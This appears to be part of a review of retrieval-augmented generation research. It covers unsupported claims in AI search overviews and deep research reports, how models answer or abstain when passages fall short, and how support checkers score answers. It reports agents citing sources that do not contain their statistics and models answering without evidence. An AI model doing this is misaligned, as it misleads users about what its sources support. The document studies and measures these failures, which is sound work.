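Two people checked 1,379 claims that the model had extracted from 100 overviews. They found that it had extracted 24 badly and had missed 273 other facts. They then labelled 100 of the cases it had judged, 20 for each of the five labels it could give. They agreed with the model on 98, and it had been too lenient on the other two.

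This agreement is much better than in the TREC evaluation, but the annotators read the same page texts as the model, so they could not find support on pages the program had not collected. The program skipped social media and video sites, which made up 14.2% of the links. Xu and colleagues counted 5,658 unsupported claims in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

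The true rate could be slightly lower than the 5.3% that Xu and colleagues treat as a minimum, because some pages changed after Google wrote the overview and before the program read them. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather queries, only 48% of claims were supported, mainly because forecasts had been updated. This category had little effect on the total because it contained only 128 of the overviews.

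A stricter definition of support would instead raise the share of unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported even if the sources backed it only in vaguer terms, as they did for 4.4% of claims. In one example, an overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. The sources gave that time for the 2025 ceremony and mentioned that the show usually lasts three and a half hours. An annotator following the strict rules of Rashkin and colleagues would probably reject this claim. Rejecting every claim that the sources backed only in vaguer terms would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%.

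Google's 11.0% also comes from a more lenient test than the TREC figures, because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and the median overview cited eight. A reader who opened only the link nearest to a claim might find support less often. The sample isn't typical of Google searches, because trending queries are mostly about current events and just over half of those sampled were about sport. Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%, but they came from only 74 overviews.

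### Deep research reports

*Deep research* systems use several language-model agents to search the web and write a long report with citations. One agent may summarise pages and another combine the summaries into notes, from which an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited three open-source systems that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in May 2026. They gave each system 20 research tasks and measured *citation recall*, the share of sentences that their citations support, out of all sentences that need a citation.

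A citation can also fail because the cited page does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from lack of support. In their audit, Hirsch and colleagues discarded any link to a page the system had never retrieved. They also traced each error to its origin and counted it as a hallucination if an agent had written something its own inputs did not support.

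| System | Citation recall | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

The remaining errors were mistakes in citing. An agent might use a fact it had received without a source, leave out the citation, or cite only some of the documents a sentence relied on. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. Readers can't check these citations, even if the sentence accurately reports what the system found.

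Citation recall alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a system hallucinates. If the shares in the table apply to all the failing sentences, hallucinations affect about 13% of the sentences that need a citation in AI-Q's reports, 8% in MS-Agent's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's, although MS-Agent has much lower recall than AI-Q. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly generated a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the likely reason is that TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, gpt-oss-20b, but they did not test the system with a stronger model.

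These are rough estimates, because another model, GPT-5 mini, judged the sentences. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, GPT-5 mini's labels for the type of error matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. The estimates also depend on which tasks are sampled. When Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q on 50 tasks instead of 20, its recall was 64.5%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Its citation precision was 87.6%, and recall was lower largely because sentences lacked the citations they needed.

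Agents tended to introduce unsupported claims when they combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts copied from a single page were misleading out of context, while the agent that turned search results into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had an error rate of 0.9%, compared with 46.6% for the notes its agents wrote from them.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes, and in the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall by about 5 points, to just under 70%, while the reports' quality scores stayed about the same. The size of the gain is uncertain because they tested only 50 tasks and each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

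## What models do when the documents fall short

If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, a model can abstain, answer correctly from its parametric knowledge, or give a wrong answer. Models also make mistakes when the passages do contain the answer. Experiments on these failures usually control what the model reads and count how often it gives each type of response.

### Twelve models with an instruction to abstain

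In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 12 open models from seven families on 600 questions, half with sufficient passages and half without. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. In many of the insufficient cases, the passages came close to answering the question, as in the *Parasite* example, but a needed passage was missing or the question asked for something slightly different.

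On average, the models still answered 64% of the questions with insufficient evidence (range 40.0–99.3%) and refused to answer 14% of those with sufficient evidence (up to 29.7%).

A model can do well on one of these measures simply by answering nearly everything or refusing a lot. SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters, refused just 0.3% of the questions with sufficient evidence, but it also answered 99.3% of the others. A better sign that a model notices missing evidence is a large difference between how often it answers with sufficient evidence and how often it answers without it. For the six sizes of Qwen3 in the test, the rates were:

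| Model | Answered, sufficient evidence | Answered, insufficient evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3% | 53.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 64.3% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.0% | 55.3% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7% | 61.3% | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 40.7% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.3% | 48.7% | 39.6 |

As Qwen3 models increased in size, the share of questions they answered with insufficient evidence did not fall steadily, but the difference between the two rates more than doubled. Phi-4 had the largest difference of the 12 models, at 41.7 points, yet it still answered 40% of such questions.

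These rates measure how often the models answered, not how often they were wrong. Some answers may have been correct from memory, even though the passages did not support them. Some refusals may also have been right, because the researchers cut off each passage at 1,600 characters, which could have removed the answer.

The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often frontier models abstain. More capable models don't necessarily abstain more. Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, including the benchmark *AbstentionBench*, that found further training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain.

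### How 2024 models handled insufficient context

In 2024, Joren and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B on FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and told them to answer only from the search results. A language model compared each response with the reference answer and labelled it a correct answer, an abstention or a hallucination, meaning a wrong answer.

Models abstained less often when they had documents. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer rather than abstain.

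A drop in abstention when models are given documents is, alone, weak evidence that documents make them overconfident, because a model should abstain less when it has the answers in front of it. The figures probably come from FreshQA, where Gemini abstained on every question without documents. The context was insufficient for 22.6% of the questions. With documents, Gemini abstained on slightly less than 22.6% of questions and Claude on much more.

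The responses to questions with insufficient context are more informative. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude answered 35–62% of these correctly. Joren and colleagues looked through such cases and found several explanations:

- **Luck.** Some questions had a yes-or-no answer or only a few options, such as which of two bands has more members. Others were ambiguous, and the model guessed the intended meaning.
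- **Memory.** The model already knew the answer, or it knew the one fact that the passages lacked. One question was about the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages named the original voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
- **Difficult reasoning.** One question required cross-referencing lists of cycling races and winners by year, and the model managed it.
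- **Labelling errors.** Either the context was sufficient after all, or the answer was wrong.

Joren and colleagues believe that knowledge from training explains most of the 35–62%. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents, compared with 59.5% of those with insufficient context. But they found many correct answers even after excluding questions that a model could answer without documents. Insufficient passages can therefore help, and a system that withheld every answer with insufficient context would lose some correct ones. Those answers would be unsupported, so a user could not verify them from the passages.

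The results looked different on the 115 questions for which people had labelled the context by hand. Of these, 52 had insufficient context. Joren and colleagues ran five models on them, adding Gemini 1.5 Flash to the other four:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
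| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

All five models abstained more often than they gave a wrong answer, although Joren and colleagues conclude from the benchmarks that models tend to do the opposite. The models also gave far fewer correct answers than on the benchmarks. One reason may be that the researchers chose questions that depend on the context, so guessing and memory would have helped less. The sample is small enough that a single question changes each rate by about two percentage points.

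### The rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

People often cite this research for a different result, that the rate of wrong answers rises from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. These figures appear in a blog post, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who co-wrote the paper. They describe only Gemma, and Joren and colleagues found that Gemma gave many more wrong answers than the other models on two of the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, for example, repeat the figures without naming the model.

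The post does not name the benchmark. It is unlikely to be HotpotQA, because Gemma correctly answered 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions that had insufficient context, so it could have answered at most 62.1% of them incorrectly.

The two rates also seem to cover different questions. The paper's charts show results without documents for a whole benchmark, but results with insufficient context for only part of it. If the questions in that part are harder, some of the rise would have occurred without any documents. On the hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, Gemma's rate of wrong answers was 34.6%, about half the 66.1% rate. The rise is therefore real for one 2024 model on one set of questions, but not a general estimate of the harm from insufficient context.

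### Distractors and random passages

Some insufficient passages do more harm than others. *Distractors* are passages that are on topic but lack the answer, and they can mislead the model. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse.

Cuconasu and colleagues compared distractors with passages unrelated to the question. They used real Google queries and 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. In the main comparison, every prompt contained the *gold passage*, the one annotators had marked as containing the answer. The researchers added either distractors, which were the highest-ranked passages without the answer, or passages drawn at random. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters.

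As expected, distractors lowered accuracy, but random passages sometimes raised it by up to about 7 percentage points, a relative gain of 35%. This suggested that adding irrelevant text to a RAG system's prompts might improve it.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gain with the original settings but found that it depended heavily on them. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the documents contained no answer, and the software cut off output after 15 tokens. A correct answer that began with a few extra words could therefore lose its ending and count as wrong. The prompt also lacked the special formatting that chat models are trained with.

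Mazuryk and colleagues then tried four newer models, added the chat formatting, raised the answer limit to 100 tokens and reworded the instruction. Accuracy without random passages improved, and adding them no longer helped several models and helped Llama 3 much less. Truncated and malformed answers had contributed substantially to the original errors. All the models were still small, but there is now little reason to add random passages.

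The harm from distractors has held up better. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure it for a single passage. They give a model a question q and a passage p that lacks the answer, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain one. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

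If the model has a 0.9 probability of abstaining, the passage's distracting effect is 0.1. A passage also scores high when the model ignores it and answers from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues mainly use the measure to compare passages for the same question. They call a passage a *weak* distractor if it scores below 0.2 and a *hard* one if it scores above 0.8.

They then gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the gold passage together with one distractor. With the gold passage alone, accuracy was between 78.5% and 84.1%. A weak distractor lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Even the model least affected by hard distractors, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, lost 5.9 points with the correct answer in the prompt.

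To find out what makes a passage distracting, Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types:

- **Related topic:** the passage is about something close to the question. For "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", it gives the birth date of his son Robert.
- **Hypothetical:** the passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different.
- **Negation:** the passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it.
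- **Modal statement:** the passage gives a wrong answer but adds that it is uncertain.

Of the four kinds of passage, modal statements were the most distracting on average and passages on a related topic the least, so being on topic is not enough to make a passage very distracting. The most distracting passages contain something that could pass for an answer to the question, which random passages rarely do.

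One of their examples is about the film that has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage links the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The researchers added a passage describing a popular misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film, although the added passage described this as incorrect. When the added passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in films, the model answered correctly.

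The same passages tended to distract all seven models, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that the effect is largely a property of the passage. Their evidence is that the passages ranked in a similar order across models, but this can happen even when some models are misled far more often than others. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B and only 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

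Better search can return more distracting passages. Amiraz and colleagues found that passages without the answer were more distracting when they ranked higher, and that adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect among the top five. They suggest that a passage the retriever wrongly ranks highly is also more likely to mislead the generator. A reranker can still improve answers overall, because it also moves passages that contain the answer towards the top.

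Distractors may also stop a model from using what it knows. When none of five passages was relevant, Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.8% of the Google queries correctly. After training on 800 other queries with hard distractors, it answered 32.0% correctly. Such a small training set could hardly have taught it the missing facts, so it probably knew many of these answers before the training.

### False and conflicting documents

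A passage can also mislead a model by containing a false answer. When Abbas, Zia and Windridge replaced values in the passages with false ones, models repeated the false value for 84.3–98.8% of the claims the researchers could classify.

Following the documents is correct for a system that should answer from them, but it also lets their errors reach the user. Models were less likely to repeat a false value when it was absurd, but small errors are harder to notice and probably more common in real documents.

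When one passage contains the right answer and another a wrong one, a model could report both. Some of the hard distractors in Amiraz and colleagues' test created this kind of conflict. Their scoring counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a model that gave both answers would have passed. The drop of 5.9 to 11.5 points therefore comes from responses that left out the right answer.

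This does not show how models would handle two equally confident sources. The generated distractors presented their wrong answers as hypothetical, uncertain or false, so a careful reader could have told that the gold passage was the one to trust. Without those hints, the passages would be insufficient under the definition Joren and colleagues use, and a model that picked one answer would be guessing, even if its choice matched the reference answer.

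### Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence

Models also get questions wrong when the passages are sufficient. In an example prompt, Cuconasu and colleagues ask who owned the *Millennium Falcon* before Han Solo. The only passage says that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game, but the model answers "Han Solo".

Joren and colleagues tested five models on hand-labelled questions with sufficient context. The models answered from 3.2% (Claude) to 25.4% (Gemma) of these questions wrongly and abstained on another 1.6–11.1%. Claude had both the fewest wrong answers and the most abstentions. On HotpotQA, where Gemini labelled the context, the four models answered only 64–72% of the questions with sufficient context correctly. Some of the remaining answers may have been faithful to the passages, because the reference answer sometimes conflicted with the source. In other cases the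 model had all the facts but failed to combine them or made an arithmetic mistake.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, argue that such failures are much more common than failures of retrieval. In April 2026, they reported splitting 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 HotpotQA questions into smaller sub-questions, or *facets*. They retrieved five passages for each facet and had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B answer it in three ways:

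- **Strict:** use only the passages, and reply "NO_ANSWER" if they do not clearly support an answer.
- **Soft:** use the passages and general knowledge.
- **Model only:** answer with no passages.

They labelled a facet *evidence overridden* if the retriever had found relevant passages and the strict prompt failed, but one of the other two prompts succeeded. They interpret this as the model relying on memory instead of the passages. The label applied to 28.4% of medical facets and 42.3% of HotpotQA facets. Only 7.0% of medical facets and 5.8% of HotpotQA facets were labelled *evidence failure*, which means the retriever had found nothing relevant.

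But the pattern of results has another explanation. If the passages are on topic but lack the answer, a model following the strict prompt should reply "NO_ANSWER", and may then answer correctly from memory when a prompt allows it. The model has not overridden any evidence, because the passages contained none about the answer.

This happened in the example Elchafei and colleagues use to illustrate the label. One facet asks whether Billy Vessels, an American football player, won the Heisman Trophy. The best passage had a similarity of 0.77 to the question. The strict prompt produced "NO_ANSWER", and the other two prompts produced the correct answer, yes. To check support, the researchers used an NLI model and subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, which gives a score between −1 and 1. The answer scored only 0.103. The researchers note that the evidence didn't fully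 support the answer, but they still label the facet as overridden.

The results for the three models also suggest that the labels do not separate missing evidence from ignored evidence:

| Dataset | Model | Evidence failure | Evidence overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.6% | 12.5% | 33.1% |
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 0.2% | 34.4% | 34.6% |
| Medical | Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
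| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.7% | 32.1% | 46.8% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 47.1% | 49.1% |

The facets were the same for every model, and retrieval did not depend on which model would answer. The share of facets with no relevant passages should therefore be the same for every model on a given dataset, but on the medical questions it ranges from 0.1% to 20.6%. The combined totals for the two labels vary much less. This would be expected if both labels mostly meant that the strict prompt had failed, and the split between them depended on the model.

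Some overridden facets probably do involve ignored evidence. When Elchafei and colleagues compared the soft prompt's answers with the passages, the scores for overridden facets clustered at both ends of the scale. Some answers were strongly contradicted by the passages, which fits their interpretation. Others were strongly supported, so the evidence was available and the strict prompt may have made the model too cautious.

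They also report that models often did better with no passages than with the strict prompt. On hard HotpotQA questions, Gemini's F1 score was 0.473 with the strict prompt, 0.515 with no passages and 0.579 with the soft prompt. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. "NO_ANSWER" shares none, so the strict prompt loses points even when abstaining is the right response to the passages.

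In another example, the passages seem to have had too much influence. The question is about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, and the reference answer is "Serb". GPT-4o mini answered correctly with no passages, but answered "Bosnian" when it was given passages and allowed to use its own knowledge. To measure how often models ignore good evidence, researchers would first have to determine which sets of passages were sufficient, without relying on any model's answers.

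## Scoring whether documents support a finished answer

A system can compare a finished answer with the retrieved passages before the user sees it, and look for claims that the passages do not support. Most checks of this kind have five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Pair each claim with passages, or with parts of them.
3. Score how well each text supports the claim.
4. Combine the scores into a verdict on each claim and on the answer.
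5. Decide whether to show the answer, withhold it or delete some of its claims.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give an example in which a user asks about the rules of a free trial. The retrieved text has four sentences, with this content:

- Only the free trial qualifies for a promotional extension. Paid plans do not.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
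- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users can ask for one extension of seven days.

The text contradicts the answer's claims that the policy applies to all users and that verification is not required. It supports the claims that the trial lasts 14 days and that verified new users can get one 7-day extension. The answer also claims that the trial includes priority email support, but the text does not mention email support.

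### Splitting the answer into claims

A single verdict of "unsupported" would not show the user which parts of this answer are right. Yu and colleagues therefore have a language model split each sentence of the answer into claims. The model doesn't see the retrieved text, so the text can't influence how the claims are worded. The model has to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because losing one can change the verdict. For example, dropping the "not" from "verification is not required" would turn an unsupported claim into a supported one.

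A claim also has to make sense on its own. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They collected examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model discard statements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own, which removed about 42% of the examples.

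One remedy is to restore the missing context. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model make each sentence self-contained before splitting it, and lets it reply "Cannot be decontextualized" if it can't. But *The Warrant Gap* (2026) explains that restoring context works against splitting. Suppose an answer states that a drug relieved pain in adults under 40. The fragment "the drug relieved pain" is broader than the original claim, but adding the age group recreates the original sentence.

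*VetScore* (2026) describes a checker for veterinary answers and includes a manual check of 120 pieces of text that a model had split. Eleven (9%) had problems. The model had changed the meaning of five, split three incompletely, left pronouns unresolved in two and produced one uninformative claim. Most problems were minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones doesn't always improve the verdict. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. It made no difference or made the verdict worse when the evidence was coarse or the labels on the smaller claims were unreliable.

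Yu and colleagues compared their full procedure with a single prompt that asked the same model, GPT-4o mini, to mark the unsupported parts of an answer. They measured F1, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged answers that had an unsupported claim) with *recall* (the share of answers with an unsupported claim that the checker flagged). On 408 answers, the full procedure scored 0.776 and the single prompt 0.727. The difference was much larger for locating the unsupported text within an answer, where the full procedure scored 0.404 and the single prompt 0.081.

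### Pairing claims with passages

A checker that reads all the retrieved text at once may miss a contradiction in one sentence. Yu and colleagues therefore start by comparing each claim with short, overlapping stretches of text. With stretches of two sentences, the free-trial example gives these labels:

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
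| No verification required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted |
| Lasts 14 days | Not found | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
| One 7-day extension for verified new users | Not found | Not found | Not found | Entailed |
| Priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The claim about the extension is supported only by the first, second and fourth sentences together, so no two neighbouring sentences are enough. The checker corrects for this by having the model read the whole text in a second pass.

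In the experiments, each stretch had 25 sentences and shared 10 with the next. Shortening the stretches to 15 sentences lowered F1 from 0.840 to 0.743 on a set of 2,675 answers, mostly by causing false alarms. The second pass raised recall from 65.5% to 71.8% on the 408 answers. It also raised recall on the larger set, but F1 did not improve because false alarms increased too.

### Long texts, paraphrases, numbers and negation

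Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, analysed the mistakes of a checker that combines the judgements of three models, and which they sell. They ran it on 29,320 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The benchmark's measure is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

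A checker that approved every claim would score 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the same checker would be right on 92% of claims in RAGTruth, the largest of the 11 datasets.

The checker was less accurate on long documents, with a balanced accuracy of 80–81% for documents of under 400 words and 76–77% for longer ones. Errors are also easy to miss when the claim is long. In one dataset, each claim is a summary of a news article, often several sentences long. One of the three models, working alone, caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The full checker caught 33, partly because it checks a summary one sentence at a time.

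The full checker's strictness also makes it reject fair paraphrases. It kept 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while the same single model kept 88%. AI agents, not people, analysed a sample of these errors and found that the full checker's own mistakes came mostly from rejecting reasonable rewordings or claims that had a trivial detail missing from the evidence.

Checking numbers can lead to rejecting supported claims, and not checking them can lead to accepting unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Some mismatches are harmless, as in Seo and colleagues' example of a document that has 1000.3 where the claim has 1000. But a model without such a rule may miss a changed number, as the NLI models did in the test by Abbas, Zia and Windridge.

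The simplest scorers, which compare words, miss negation. *RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one that calculates the share of an answer's words that do not occur in the retrieved text, ignoring very common words. Standard lists of common words include "not". With such a list, the claim "verification is not required" is reduced to "verification" and "required". Both words occur in the text about the free trial, so the contradicted claim scores as fully supported.

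### NLI models, trained checkers and large judges

The earliest scorers still in use are NLI models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) traces the current form of the task to NLI-style scorers such as SummaC and to the benchmark TRUE, both from 2022.

An NLI model can do badly when used off the shelf. *RAGScope* tested scorers on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth and measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random bad answer as riskier than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. A small NLI model scored 0.560 and took 146 milliseconds per answer. The share of missing words scored 0.779 in under a millisecond, even though it can't detect negation.

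This comparison is partly unfair to NLI because the model had to judge whole answers against only three sentences of the source, so the test skipped the splitting step and much of the pairing. The word count also benefited from mixing three tasks. Hallucinations were much more common in one task than in the others, so a score could do well just by separating the tasks. Within single tasks, the word count averaged 0.689.

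Other checkers are small language models trained only for this task. MiniCheck is the best known. According to Seo and colleagues, its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing NLI dataset and 21,000 generated by a much larger model. HalluGuard (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) has 4 billion parameters. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a justification that cites the document. With the reasoning switched off, its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact fell from 75.7% to 67.6%.

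A checker's accuracy can vary a lot between tasks. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a MiniCheck model with under a billion parameters on 120 RAGTruth answers. Its AUROC was 0.950 for question answering but only 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks.

Developers can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a document supports a claim. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 models they tested. The best of them, o1, did much better than MiniCheck on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

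In 2026, several companies released *decision models*, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers and write no text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the decision model Jev came within three points of GPT-6, at 0.36% of the price, when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text. It fell behind when the judge had to derive the verdict, as in maths, code and logic. Checking a multi-hop claim may also require some derivation, so cheap scorers could be weakest on the claims where retrieval most often falls short.

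### Current accuracy and cost

By November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. GauntletScore, which uses two of them along with a general-purpose model, scored about the same as the leader. The table compares some of these systems with older ones.

| System | Type | LLM-AggreFact | RAGTruth part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | 87.8% |
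| Nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General-purpose judge | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose judge | 75.9% | 84.3% |
| HalluGuard | Trained checker | 75.7% | 84.0% |

One-point differences in score mean little, since GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. Progress has been slow. Every leading system still scores around 60% on one of the 11 datasets, which has expert-written questions.

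Support checkers differ far more in cost than in accuracy. An early comparison in LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* put the cost of checking the benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with small models. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a company that sells RAG systems, compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 of the benchmark's claims and found that Jev cost $0.048 per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. At those rates, checking an answer with 20 claims would cost about 18 cents with Astra and a tenth of a cent with Jev.

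The two models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, but Jev approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found an even sharper contrast on 2,675 RAGTruth answers:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
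| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

An operator who wants to keep unsupported answers from users would prefer GPT-6 Sol, while one who cares more about not losing good answers would prefer Decider.

Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real hallucinations. RAGTruth's annotators missed many, so a strict model loses points under the original labels for finding them. When other annotators rechecked 408 of the dataset's answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 answers, apparently the same ones as in the table, and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original annotators had.

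Other datasets in the benchmark have similar problems. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, about 16% in total. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth of nine models. Scoring errors can also distort comparisons between RAG systems. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic scorers misjudge the overall accuracy of systems by inconsistent amounts.

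Deleting every claim that a fairly accurate checker rejects can remove more supported claims than unsupported ones. On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 unsupported claims and missed 282, but it also rejected 1,396 supported claims, so 59% of its rejections were mistakes. This happens because supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by about twelve to one.

### Why the maximum and the mean fail

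After a scorer compares a claim with each passage, the system has to combine the scores. Taking the highest score can hide a missing hop, as in the *Parasite* example. If the birth-year passage scores 0.90 and the award passage 0.05, a system with a threshold of 0.5 approves the answer even though no passage names the director. Adding the director passage, with a score of 0.30, would leave the maximum at 0.90, so the maximum can't distinguish complete from incomplete evidence.

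Averaging, which dilutes a strong contradiction, can even lead the system to approve the contradicted claim. Suppose the claim is "The free trial is open to all users", and three promotional pages seem to support it while the official policy contradicts it:

| Passage | Support | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional page 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Promotional page 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
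| Promotional page 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Official policy | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Support has the highest mean, so the system approves the claim even though the policy clearly excludes existing users.

The scores for separate claims also have to be combined into a verdict on the whole answer. Yu and colleagues flag the answer if any claim fails, so the checker's errors add up across claims. If a checker passes 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer with ten claims has about a 35% chance of passing (0.9¹⁰).

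### SURE-RAG

In May 2026, Qiu and colleagues tested a method called SURE-RAG that combines the scores with a trained classifier. A small model first gives each pair of claim and passage a probability of support, refutation and neutrality. The program turns these into features of the whole set of passages, in four groups:

- whether the passages cover the answer's main claims
- the highest support, the highest refutation and the average neutrality
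- how uncertain the scores are and how much the passages disagree or conflict
- how uncertain the retriever was, if this is available

A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the answer is supported, refuted or lacks sufficient evidence. To decide whether to show the answer, the system calculates

s = P(SUPPORTED) − βu

Here u is a penalty for uncertainty, disagreement, conflict and missing coverage, and β is the penalty's weight. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and s is at least the threshold τ. For example, with β = 0.5 and τ = 0.6, an answer with P(SUPPORTED) = 0.80 and u = 0.2 has s = 0.70, so it passes. If u is 0.6 instead, s is 0.50 and the system abstains.

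Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 test and training examples from HotpotQA, with five passages each. They removed a needed passage from some examples and changed the answer in others so that the passages contradicted it. They measured Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. SURE-RAG scored 0.9075 after calibration, compared with 0.6516 for averaging and 0.5948 for taking the maximum, both of which used the same small model.

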